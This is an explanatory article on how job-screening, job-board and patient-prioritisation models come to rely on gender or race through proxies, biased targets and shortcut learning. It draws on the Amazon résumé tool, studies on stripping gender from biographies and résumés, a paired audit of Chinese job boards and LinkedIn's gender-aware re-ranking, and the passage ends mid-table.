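# Gender and Race as Shortcuts in Job Recommendation and Patient Prioritisation Systems

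## How a prediction system comes to rely on gender or race

Employers, job boards and hospitals use prediction systems to choose whom to interview, which vacancies to show each person, and which patients to treat first. Some of these systems have scored people differently by gender or race, in several cases even though nobody had entered either one. Gender and race are protected attributes, which means the law restricts treating people unequally because of them. Medical sources mostly write "sex" where hiring sources write "gender", but the technical question of how the attribute got into the score is the same in both fields.

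A model uses gender if changing a person's gender, or details that reveal it, would change the score. Results can also differ between groups without such dependence, for example because the groups differ in experience or illness. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give an example where outsiders cannot tell which of these has happened. A 2016 investigation looked at which neighbourhoods Amazon had chosen for free same-day delivery. In many US cities, the service covered more than double the share of White residents that it did of Black residents. Amazon said that it had based its decisions on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor.

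### Inputs, target, score and cut-off

A prediction system turns facts about a person into a number. These facts, called inputs, might be the words on a résumé, a blood pressure reading or the pixels of a scan. To build the system, developers collect past cases in which the answer, called the target, is already on record. The target might be "was hired" or "cost next year". Training is an automatic search for the rule that best reproduces the target from the inputs in those cases, and the resulting rule is the model. The model uses a new person's inputs to produce a score, and the organisation acts on that score, often through a cut-off such as "interview everyone above 0.5".

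For a yes-or-no target, the score is an estimated probability. The best possible model returns the average of the target *y* among people who share the same inputs *x*. A score of 0.30 from such a model means the employer hired about 30 of every 100 past applicants with the same inputs.

Someone has to choose the target a system predicts, but the computer, rather than a person, works out how much each input counts. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explained both steps to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law. An employer who wants "good" employees must first define "good" in a measurable way, and reasonable people will disagree about how. The computer then finds the details that best separate the "good" examples from the rest, and it necessarily treats the examples as the truth.

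Developers usually test a model by setting some of the records aside before training and measuring how well the model predicts them. This held-out test detects a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot detect a fault that the training and held-out records share.

### Two definitions of a shortcut

A model can pass a held-out test by using a rule that nobody intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such rules shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. In their toy example, they trained a neural network (a model with many adjustable numbers that can learn directly from images or text) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top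 right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned position instead of shape.

Their medical example is a study of chest X-rays by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The researchers trained networks on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and tested them on scans from those hospitals and from Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so the hospital alone was a strong clue to the label. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than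 a random scan without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking scans by hospital, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on held-out scans from those hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case as a model detecting the token instead of the pneumonia, but the token findings in the original study come from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. That network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The token helped but was not necessary, since most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

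A further experiment gives better evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital a scan came from. The team drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on held-out scans and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on held-out scans rose to 0.899 even though the network was worse at detecting pneumonia, scoring only 0.641 in Indiana.

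Geirhos and colleagues extend the idea of shortcut learning to fairness, using Amazon's résumé-scoring tool as their example. They write that "some—but not all" problems of unfair algorithmic decisions have to do with shortcut learning.

A metal token has nothing to do with the lungs, so any reliance on it is a mistake, but sex and race are harder to judge in medicine. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model without that information may diagnose less accurately. A model that relies on it too heavily, however, may miss breast cancer in men. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the influence of such an attribute as the sum of two parts. One part reflects biology and may improve the predictions. The other is the shortcut, which they redefine as an effect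 of the attribute that "does not considerably improve performance" but reduces fairness. They define fairness as equal performance across groups of patients, and let the user decide how much improvement is considerable.

Brown and colleagues also distinguish between a model encoding race and using it. A model encodes race if a second model can recover race from its internal values. That alone does not show that race influences the diagnosis, so they devised a test of whether it does.

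### Five routes from the attribute to the score

Gender or race can affect a model's scores because developers include it as an input, other inputs act as proxies for it, the target is biased, the model learns from users' clicks and replies, or the training data contain too few examples of one group. Several of these causes often occur in the same system.

Some medical formulas and models take sex or race as an explicit input. Whether this changes the predictions depends on whether, in the records, the group helps predict the target once the other inputs are known. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) states this condition formally. Let *X* be the other inputs, *A* the group and *Y* the target. If P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *X*, *A*), the best possible model gains nothing from *A*. If the two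 probabilities differ, a model with *A* can predict *Y* better than one without it.

A prediction system can rely on gender or race even when that attribute is left out of its data, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is an input that carries information about the attribute, such as the name of a women's college. *How big data is unfair*, an essay on downes.ca, argues that any sufficiently rich set of inputs contains race and gender "redundantly", whether or not anyone recorded them. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that predicted which employees would soon quit. The distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Given residential segregation, distance could also be a proxy for race, and Evolv dropped it, while other companies went on using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious rule for deciding when a useful input is too closely tied to a protected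 attribute.

Proxies can be invisible to people. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) examines models that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where a human reader would not notice race or sex. It uses training sets deliberately unbalanced by race and sex to study whether the models would pick up the imbalance.

A target is biased if it measures what we care about less accurately for one group than for another. Arrests are a poor measure of crime where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, and performance reviews reflect any prejudice the managers had. The textbook's *Introduction* calls such errors especially critical because they are guaranteed to bias the predictions, whereas errors in the inputs may not. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls the problem "label bias" and considers it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

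*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) models a past decision-maker who recognised qualified members of a disadvantaged group with a probability β below 1. In hiring, such errors also tend to last, because an employer that rejects a qualified woman never sees her work and so cannot use it to correct the record that marks her as unsuitable.

A job board often does not know who got the job, so it can train its model to predict clicks or replies instead, much as search engines treat a click as a sign that a result was relevant. Suppose recruiters reply less often to women than to men with the same profile. A model trained on those replies will rank women lower, so fewer recruiters will see them, and the next round of data will contain even fewer replies to women. The system's output therefore helps produce its future training data, which need not happen when a model is trained on a fixed archive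 of old decisions.

*On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (2025) distinguishes a sample that is too small overall from one that under-represents a particular group. Under-representation does harm when different signs predict success in different groups. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm whose few excellent older employees have different credentials from its many excellent younger ones. A model trained on these employees will learn the younger group's credentials and undervalue the others. Suppose the data cover 400 men and 100 women. A rule that is right for 90% of the men and 60% of the women is right for 84% of everyone, so training for overall accuracy tends to favour it over a rule that is right for 80% of each group. The favoured rule need not use gender. It may just fit the men better, in which case the results differ by gender even though gender plays no part in the score.

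### A worked example

An invented example shows how a biased target and a proxy can combine. An employer has records of 500 equally skilled past applicants, 400 men and 100 women. It hired 60% of the men and 30% of the women. The word "women's", as in the name of a sports team, appears on 40% of the women's résumés and none of the men's. Among the women, the word made no difference to who was hired.

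| Past applicants | Number | Hired | Score if gender is an input | Score if gender is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Women without the word | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Women with the word | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With gender removed, the model can distinguish the résumés only by whether they contain the word. The employer hired 12 of the 40 applicants with the word, which gives a score of 0.30, and 258 of the other 460, which gives about 0.56. Every man now scores 0.56, while the women average 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.56, or about 0.46.

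So removing gender shrinks the gap from 0.30 to about 0.10. Only the women without the word gain, because the system can no longer distinguish them from the men. For the women with the word, their scores don't change. With a cut-off of 0.5, the employer would interview every man and 60 of the women, and would turn away 40 women who are as skilled as anyone else on the list.

A single word is a weak proxy for gender, but a real résumé contains many words. If some combination of them picked out 90% of the women and none of the men, the same calculation would give men about 0.59 and women about 0.33. That gap is nearly as large as in the model that had gender as an input.

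### When a biased target makes the rule look right

Mean squared error is a common measure of a model's accuracy. It is the squared difference between each applicant's score and outcome (1 for hired, 0 for not hired), averaged over all applicants. In the example, a model that gives everyone the overall hiring rate of 0.54 has an error of 0.248. Adding the word lowers the error to 0.243, and adding gender itself lowers it to 0.234. The expected errors are the same on held-out records from the same employer. The differences are small, but the error falls as the model tracks gender more closely.

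Barocas (2019) argues in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that models trained on past decisions tainted by prejudice seem to perform well by standard evaluation methods. Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about biased measurement and data collection in general. Predicting the observed data accurately can then mean making systematic errors about the people the model is meant for, and no one can detect those errors from the same data without already knowing how the bias works.

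Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that fail when conditions change, as the pneumonia network did in Indiana. The hiring rule fits this definition poorly because it may never fail in that way. It predicts "was hired" correctly, and would do so again at a second employer with the same hiring habits. It is a shortcut only relative to what the employer intended, which was to find skilled people. Geirhos and colleagues allow this reading, since they say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

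Under stricter definitions, fewer inputs count as shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with a different problem, the automatic choice of algorithms, divides inputs into core and spurious ones. A spurious input adds information about the target beyond what the core inputs provide during training, but not in deployment. If the same managers keep making decisions as before, the word "women's" will keep predicting those decisions, so it is not a shortcut by this definition.

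Brown and colleagues' definition has the same problem, because performance and fairness are both normally calculated against the recorded target. In the example, gender improves performance slightly, and anyone who considered that improvement substantial would have to conclude that the model does not use gender as a shortcut.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that researchers disagree about what is wrong with spurious correlations. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation does not hold on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. All four objections apply to the hospital token. But the correlation with the word "women's" may hold on new data, so the objection to using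 it has to be that it is irrelevant or harmful.

We can still show that such a rule is factually wrong, and not just objectionable, but only if we know something about the true outcome. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes when an extra input makes a model worse. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded target, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* the extra input. Suppose that among people with the same *X*, *Z* goes up with *Y′* but down with *Y*, or the reverse. If the prediction is also linear in *Z*, adding *Z* improves the prediction of *Y′* and worsens the prediction of *Y*.

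Their illustration compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. It takes fewer offences to build up that record there, so this person has probably offended less. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, he or she will probably also offend less in future, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests therefore ranks the two people the wrong way round once it has the neighbourhood as an input. The same reasoning applies to employment. If a firm held women to a higher standard for promotion, then a woman is probably more capable than a man with the same number of promotions, but a model trained on the firm's promotions would rate her lower. The theorem also covers the worked example, in which the word is unrelated to skill, so the model predicts skill better without the word.

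Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on synthetic patient records modelled on real ones, using two models that predicted future medical costs. One had 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending. The other had 128, all about current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Because the smaller model left out past spending as well as race and sex, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from removing race and sex alone.

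## Amazon's résumé-scoring tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants, and the software gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's". The case has become the standard example of a hiring model that disadvantages women, although nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The article relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

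### What Reuters reported

Amazon based the team at its engineering hub in Edinburgh, where it grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting and rate candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One of Dastin's sources said the team hoped for an engine that would take in 100 résumés and pick out the top five, whom Amazon would then hire.

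The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés had been sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. A phrase such as "women's chess club captain" lowered a candidate's rating, as did a degree from either of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. One person said the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

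Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. Executives lost hope for the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One source said the company kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again "with a focus on diversity". ERE (2022), a trade site for recruiters, later described a leaked memo indicating that Amazon was still pursuing the idea, with a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation.

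### How a word acquires a weight

Dastin does not state what the models were trained to predict. The simplest explanation assumes that they predicted whether an applicant was hired, and that each model had one adjustable number, or weight, for each term. Training would then raise the weights of terms more common on the résumés of people Amazon hired, and lower the weights of terms more common on the other résumés.

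Almost every applicant for a software job lists a programming language, so those terms do little to separate hired applicants from rejected ones, and their weights stay near zero. Dastin's sources likewise said the models gave little significance to skills that were common across IT applicants. The models then had to rely on rarer terms to separate the two groups. If Amazon had hired a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants, "women's" and the names of women's colleges would get negative weights, just as "women's" lowered scores in the earlier worked example.

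Verbs are less obvious because both men and women use them. The employer in that example hired 60% of 400 men and 30% of 100 women. Suppose that "executed" appears on 30% of the men's résumés and 10% of the women's, and that using it does not affect the chance of being hired within either group. The employer then hired 75 of the 130 applicants who used the verb (58%) and 195 of the 370 who did not (53%). The verb gets a positive weight only because men use it more.

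This explanation works only if past decisions disfavoured women; a mostly male pool of applicants is not enough. If the employer had hired 60% of the women as well as 60% of the men, the word "women's" would have had a weight of about zero, apart from chance variation, however few women had applied. The imbalance would matter by itself if the models rated résumés by their resemblance to past ones, since anything rare in the pool would then count against a candidate. Dastin writes only that the models learned by "observing patterns" in the résumés, which fits either design, so the article doesn't establish whether Amazon's managers had favoured men.

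Editing out terms did not guarantee that the models would stop discriminating. Setting the weight of "women's" to zero leaves every other weight unchanged, including those of the verbs more common on men's résumés. If the team also retrained the models without the word, terms that often appear alongside it could take its place. With one weight per term, the 500 models would have had 25 million weights in total, and most of the terms would not look gendered to a person checking the list.

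### How strong the evidence is

Amazon published no data, code or error rates, and no outsider has tested the tool. Nobody has said how much the word "women's" lowered a candidate's rating. The drop could have been a small fraction of a star or several stars. The detail about verbs comes from a single person.

Whether recruiters used the tool is also in dispute. In an early version of the Reuters story, carried by Arab News (2018), Amazon declined to comment on the engine. The updated version adds Amazon's statement that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them, and Dastin notes that Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) nevertheless presents the statement as a denial of the sources'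 account, though both could be true if recruiters saw the ratings but did not formally assess anyone by them.

The Verge quoted a source at Amazon who said that the company had used the program only in trials and had eventually fixed the gender bias. This account is hard to reconcile with the doubts of Dastin's sources, and there are no published results that could settle the disagreement. The program is best described as a trial tool whose output some recruiters saw. There is no evidence about whether any woman lost a job because of it.

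Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and that its results were almost random. This is compatible with gender bias, because a score can be nearly unrelated to skill and still be lower for women on average. But the unreliable results make Amazon's tool a poor example of a model that works well apart from its bias, and they gave the company a reason unrelated to fairness to abandon it.

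Many retellings go beyond what Dastin reported. Fortune (2018) wrote that the team had decided it was "impossible" to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate, but Dastin's sources had said only that there was no guarantee it wouldn't. Gizmodo turned the 500 parallel models into 500 iterations, as if the team had tried 500 times to remove the bias. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of its own engineers and cancelled the project after a year. Silicon Republic attributed the statement that recruiters had looked at the recommendations to Amazon itself. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies three years of regular use.

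Dastin's article never mentions applicants' names, so it doesn't support another version of the story, in which Amazon removed them without success. The case is therefore no evidence about whether removing names helps. The article also doesn't establish that gender was missing from the tool's inputs, although Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) write in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* that it was. Evidence on what happens when developers remove gender from the text has to come from published experiments.

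### Biographies without names or pronouns

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which stated the person's occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. One model recorded only which words occurred, a second averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and a third was a neural network that processed the words in order. The researchers trained each model once on this remaining text and once on a "scrubbed" version without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms".

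For each occupation they compared the share of women whom the model classified correctly with the share of men. On the full text, the simplest model recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Among the surgeons whom a recruiter would find with this model, their share would be

0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 11.6%.

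Across occupations, whichever gender was in the minority tended to have the lower recognition rate. The researchers also removed first names and swapped the other gender words, leaving the rest of each biography unchanged. This changed the predicted occupation for between 4.6% and 12.2% of people, depending on the model, which is direct evidence that the models used gender.

In this task, scrubbing narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but some gaps remained large. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74. The team then trained separate models to predict gender from the scrubbed text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The simplest model was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

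The scrubbing list did not include the word "women". Once the pronouns were gone, the neural network put more weight on "women", and on words such as "husband" and "mother", when predicting every occupation. This is the kind of substitution that worried Dastin's sources. Deleting a word from the training data also does not stop a model from using it later. When the researchers gave unscrubbed biographies to the network trained on scrubbed ones, it put more weight on "she" than the network that had seen the word in training, probably because the embeddings came from other web text that contained it.

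The target in this experiment was the occupation recorded in each person's biography, which, unlike a record of past hiring decisions, did not depend on a manager's opinion. The gaps still appeared, perhaps because men and women describe themselves differently or, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, because they have different specialities within an occupation. An accurate target alone would not have prevented them. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall gap of about 6 percentage points for a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on a smaller version of the same dataset.

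### Stripping gender from real résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc tested removal on résumés much closer to Amazon's. They had 709,000 from applicants to eight US technology firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm had called the applicant back. Men and women often apply for different jobs, which would be enough to reveal gender, so they paired each man, where they could, with a woman who had the same level of degree and field of study, and similar skills and experience. That left 348,000 résumés.

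They then removed more and more text and used the AUC (0.5 is guessing) to measure how well a model could still identify gender.

| Removed from the résumés | Model | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
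| No further removal | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 5,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.76 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

Switching to BigBird, a neural network that takes account of each word's context, raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.82 on the same text, so a better model may detect gender in résumés where it is fairly well hidden from a simple one. A general-purpose method for removing gender from word embeddings barely helped, lowering a third model's AUC from 0.68 to 0.67.

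The terms most predictive of women included "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley", a women's college. Those most predictive of men included "scout" and "forklift". The researchers had deleted the words "sorority" and "fraternity", but Greek letters, presumably from the names of such societies, still indicated gender, with "zeta" pointing to women and "tau" to men. Among verbs, "organized" and "volunteered" pointed to women, and "competed" and "surpassed" to men. The 20 verbs most predictive of men include neither "executed" nor "captured", so the study supports the general point about verbs but not the two examples from Amazon.

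Parasurama and Sedoc trained another model to predict which applicants got a callback, so they could measure how removing terms affected its performance. They could remove terms until the AUC for predicting gender was about 0.7 without making the callback model worse. Removing more terms did make it worse, and it was useless by the time gender was almost impossible to guess.

The true trade-off may differ from these figures. The researchers did not retrain the gender model after each removal, and a retrained model might have used clues that the original did not. They also seem to have used the stripped résumés only to test the callback model, which might have performed better if it had been trained on them. They did not report whether the callback model rated women lower than men. The experiment shows that résumés encode gender, but not that a screening model would use that information.

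### Tests from 2026

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) replaced male words with female ones in 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical training programme. Their models still identified gender with up to 68% accuracy, but this is weak evidence that gender cues remained, because 69% of the letters were about men and always guessing "male" would have been slightly more accurate.

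Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) got much clearer results in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, though their test was also easier. They wrote anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with men or women of four ethnic groups. A language model's F1 score for identifying gender, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with no additions, 0.77 with languages and activities, and 0.98 with all the additions. When 18 language models scored the résumés, the male versions ranked slightly higher on average in all four ethnic groups. The additions were deliberate stereotypes, which may explain why hobbies were so informative here when deleting them from real résumés had made almost no difference.

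Software that writes résumés can also add clues to gender. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier still identified the gender of the original name with 67% to 88% accuracy across the three main models. The models had used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women, even though the qualifications were identical. The classifier could hardly tell whether the name had been German or Turkish. Leininger and colleagues caution that being able to recover gender from a résumé is not direct evidence of discriminatory hiring.

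*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines a system in everyday use at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex stopped showing its recruiters candidates' names and photos in 2021. Since 2023 it has given them a list of candidates recommended by a model that compares the text of each CV with the job advertisement. Over 27 months, women in the database were 0.70 times as likely as men to be among the model's top picks. They were 0.81 times as likely as men to be contacted when recruiters ignored the list and searched for themselves, and 0.85 times as likely when recruiters consulted it.

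Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. However, the ratios compare all the women in the database with all the men, whatever their occupations, so part of the gap may reflect which jobs employers were advertising. Recruiters also decided when to consult the list, and may have done so more for some kinds of job than others. Kaya and Bogers did not test whether changing the gender clues in individual CVs changed the scores, so their study shows a difference in results but does not establish that the model uses gender.

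## Recommendations on job boards

Job boards recommend vacancies to job seekers and candidates to recruiters. Outsiders can test the recommendations to job seekers directly by creating pairs of fictitious people who differ only in gender and comparing the vacancies each sees. This test, called a paired audit, can establish whether a system uses gender, which Kaya and Bogers could not establish for Jobindex.

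### An audit of four Chinese job boards

In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) describe a paired audit of China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. To their knowledge, it was the first outside audit of job boards' recommendations. Earlier audits had studied job advertisements on social networks. They do not name the boards, all of which required users to state their gender.

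On each board, the researchers chose 35 job types, each a combination of an industry and an occupation. Some were mostly male, some mostly female and some balanced, and they ranged from entry-level to senior jobs. For every job type, they created two pairs of profiles in each of four cities, one with 3 years of experience and one with 13, making 1,120 pairs in all. Each pair consisted of a man and a woman with the same education, experience, pay and goals, who differed only in their declared gender and a name to match it.

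Both profiles in a pair went live at the same moment, and the researchers immediately recorded the vacancies recommended to each, which they call Round 0. Two weeks later they logged back in to both profiles, applied to the first ten vacancies on each list, refreshed the page and received ten more. They repeated this twice, at two-week intervals. The experiment ended in April 2021, so its results describe the boards as they were then.

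Of the vacancies recommended to one member of a pair, 87.6% were also recommended to the other. The rest differed as follows.

| Vacancies shown to women, compared with men | Shown to only one of the pair | All recommended vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.54% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.19% less | 0.9% less |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 standard deviations more |
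| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 standard deviations less |

To measure wording, Zhang and Kuhn took the 172 most common words and phrases in the advertisements and scored each from 0 to 4, with one point for every source that classified it as typically female. The four sources were a set of published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. They added up the scores in each advertisement, and did the same for male wording. A standard deviation measures how far an advertisement's score typically lies from the average.

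The two columns of the table show the same finding with and without the vacancies that both profiles saw. Those vacancies contribute no difference, so including them shrinks every gap to 12.4% of its size. The pay gap, for example, falls from 1.54% to about 0.2% (0.124 × 1.54%). A pay gap of around 1.5% quoted from this audit is therefore consistent with the 0.2%.

### Why the first round shows that gender was an input

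When a profile is first published, its owner has not applied for any jobs and no recruiter has viewed it. In Round 0, the board therefore has only the profile's contents to match with vacancies or with the profiles of similar people. In later rounds, it can also use data on which recruiters viewed the profile and which jobs the person applied for.

A board that did not use gender would still give the two profiles different lists, because boards handle requests one after another and many spread good vacancies among their users. But the vacancies shown to only one profile would be a random mix, so across 1,120 pairs their average characteristics would be about the same for men and women.

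Among the Round 0 vacancies shown to only one of the pair, those shown to the woman had 0.55 standard deviations more female wording (standard error 0.03) and asked for 0.17 years less experience than those shown to the man. The pay gap was not statistically significant in that round. Nothing in the profiles except gender and name could have caused the differences in wording and experience, so the boards must have used one or the other. Zhang and Kuhn think it was the declared gender, because a board that requires users to state their gender has little reason to guess it from a name. They add that China permits recommendation systems to use gender.

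Round 0, the first round, excludes learning from reactions to these particular profiles. A board may still have trained its matching model on years of other people's applications and recruiters' replies, and the audit could not detect whether it had.

The lists then became less alike. In Round 0, 9.7% of the top ten vacancies were unique to one member of the pair. The figure rose to 12.2% two weeks later, after recruiters had had time to view the profiles but before the profiles were used to apply for anything, and to 17.6% by the end. Pairs that recruiters had viewed more often also had more vacancies unique to one gender, which suggests that the boards were learning from recruiters' interest.

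Over the same period, the gap in female wording across all the vacancies grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10. The gaps in pay, experience and firm size showed no significant trend. The vacancies shown to only one gender were about as stereotyped in Round 0 as in the experiment as a whole, so the wording gap seems to have grown mainly because the number of such vacancies rose. The fictitious applicants applied for whatever the board put at the top, whereas a real woman could ignore those suggestions and might then receive different ones.

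### Whether such small gaps matter

A pay gap of 0.2% comes to about 390 yuan a year, or roughly 60 US dollars, on advertised salaries that averaged 206,000 yuan. The audit's design kept this figure low because both profiles listed the same desired occupation, industry and city, which left the boards little room to treat them differently. The audit therefore measures steering within an occupation, but not whether boards steer women towards lower-paid occupations.

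The differences in wording are easier to notice. The word "figure", in the sense of a person's body, was 18 percentage points more common in vacancies shown only to the woman than in those shown only to the man. "Careful" was 9 points more common and "marriage leave" 7, while "leadership" was 5 points more common in the vacancies shown only to the man.

None of the profiles mentioned flexible hours, night work or travel, so the boards were in effect using gender to guess what the person wanted. Zhang and Kuhn argue that this saves time for a woman whose preferences are typical but makes the search harder for one who would happily work nights for a commission. It can also distort the evidence about what women want, since men and women who are shown different jobs will appear to choose different jobs. They suggest that boards ask people about their preferences instead of inferring them.

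Trials with the French public employment service give some evidence that stated preferences are useful. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) started from two existing recommenders, one based on what job seekers said they wanted and the other on their predicted chance of being hired. In a randomised experiment, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined the two. The trials did not test for gender gaps.

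### LinkedIn's scores and the likelihood of a reply

LinkedIn's matching system referred more men than women for open jobs, even though gender was not an input. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* attributes this to the system ranking candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or respond to a recruiter. John Jersin, a former vice president at LinkedIn, said the algorithms excluded name, age, gender and race but still detected patterns of behaviour that differed between men and women.

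According to the article, men are more likely to apply for jobs that demand more experience than they have, and they engage more aggressively with recruiters. If a man and a woman are equally qualified and he is more likely to reply, he gets the higher score. Such a score is useful to recruiters because unanswered messages waste their time. But it measures eagerness as well as suitability, and a recruiter who treats it as a measure of suitability alone will underrate many women. The article gives no figures for the size of the effect.

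Other boards chose different remedies. Monster also uses data on behaviour, but relies on employers to report whether the candidates it sends are representative. ZipRecruiter's algorithms ignore names and classify people by 64 other types of information. Neither company discloses exactly how its system works, so outsiders cannot tell how effective these measures are.

### Re-ranking candidates by gender

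LinkedIn's own remedy, introduced in 2018, leaves the scores as they are and changes the order in which recruiters see the candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, set out the rule. The system first finds everyone who matches the recruiter's search criteria and calculates each gender's share *p* of that group. It then fills the list from the top. For place number *k*:

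1. Each gender should have at least *p* × *k* of the first *k* places, rounded down, and at most *p* × *k*, rounded up.
2. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the place goes to its highest-scoring remaining candidate.
3. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that has not reached its maximum.

Suppose that 40% of the people who match a search are women. The eight highest scores belong to men and run from 0.95 down to 0.80. The next four belong to women and run from 0.79 down to 0.73. Ranked by score alone, the first ten places would go to eight men followed by two women. The rule produces this list instead:

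| Place | Minimum women so far | Minimum men so far | Who gets the place | Score | Place by score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Man | 0.92 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Woman | 0.79 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Man | 0.90 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Woman | 0.77 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Man | 0.88 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | Man | 0.86 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | Woman | 0.75 | 11 |
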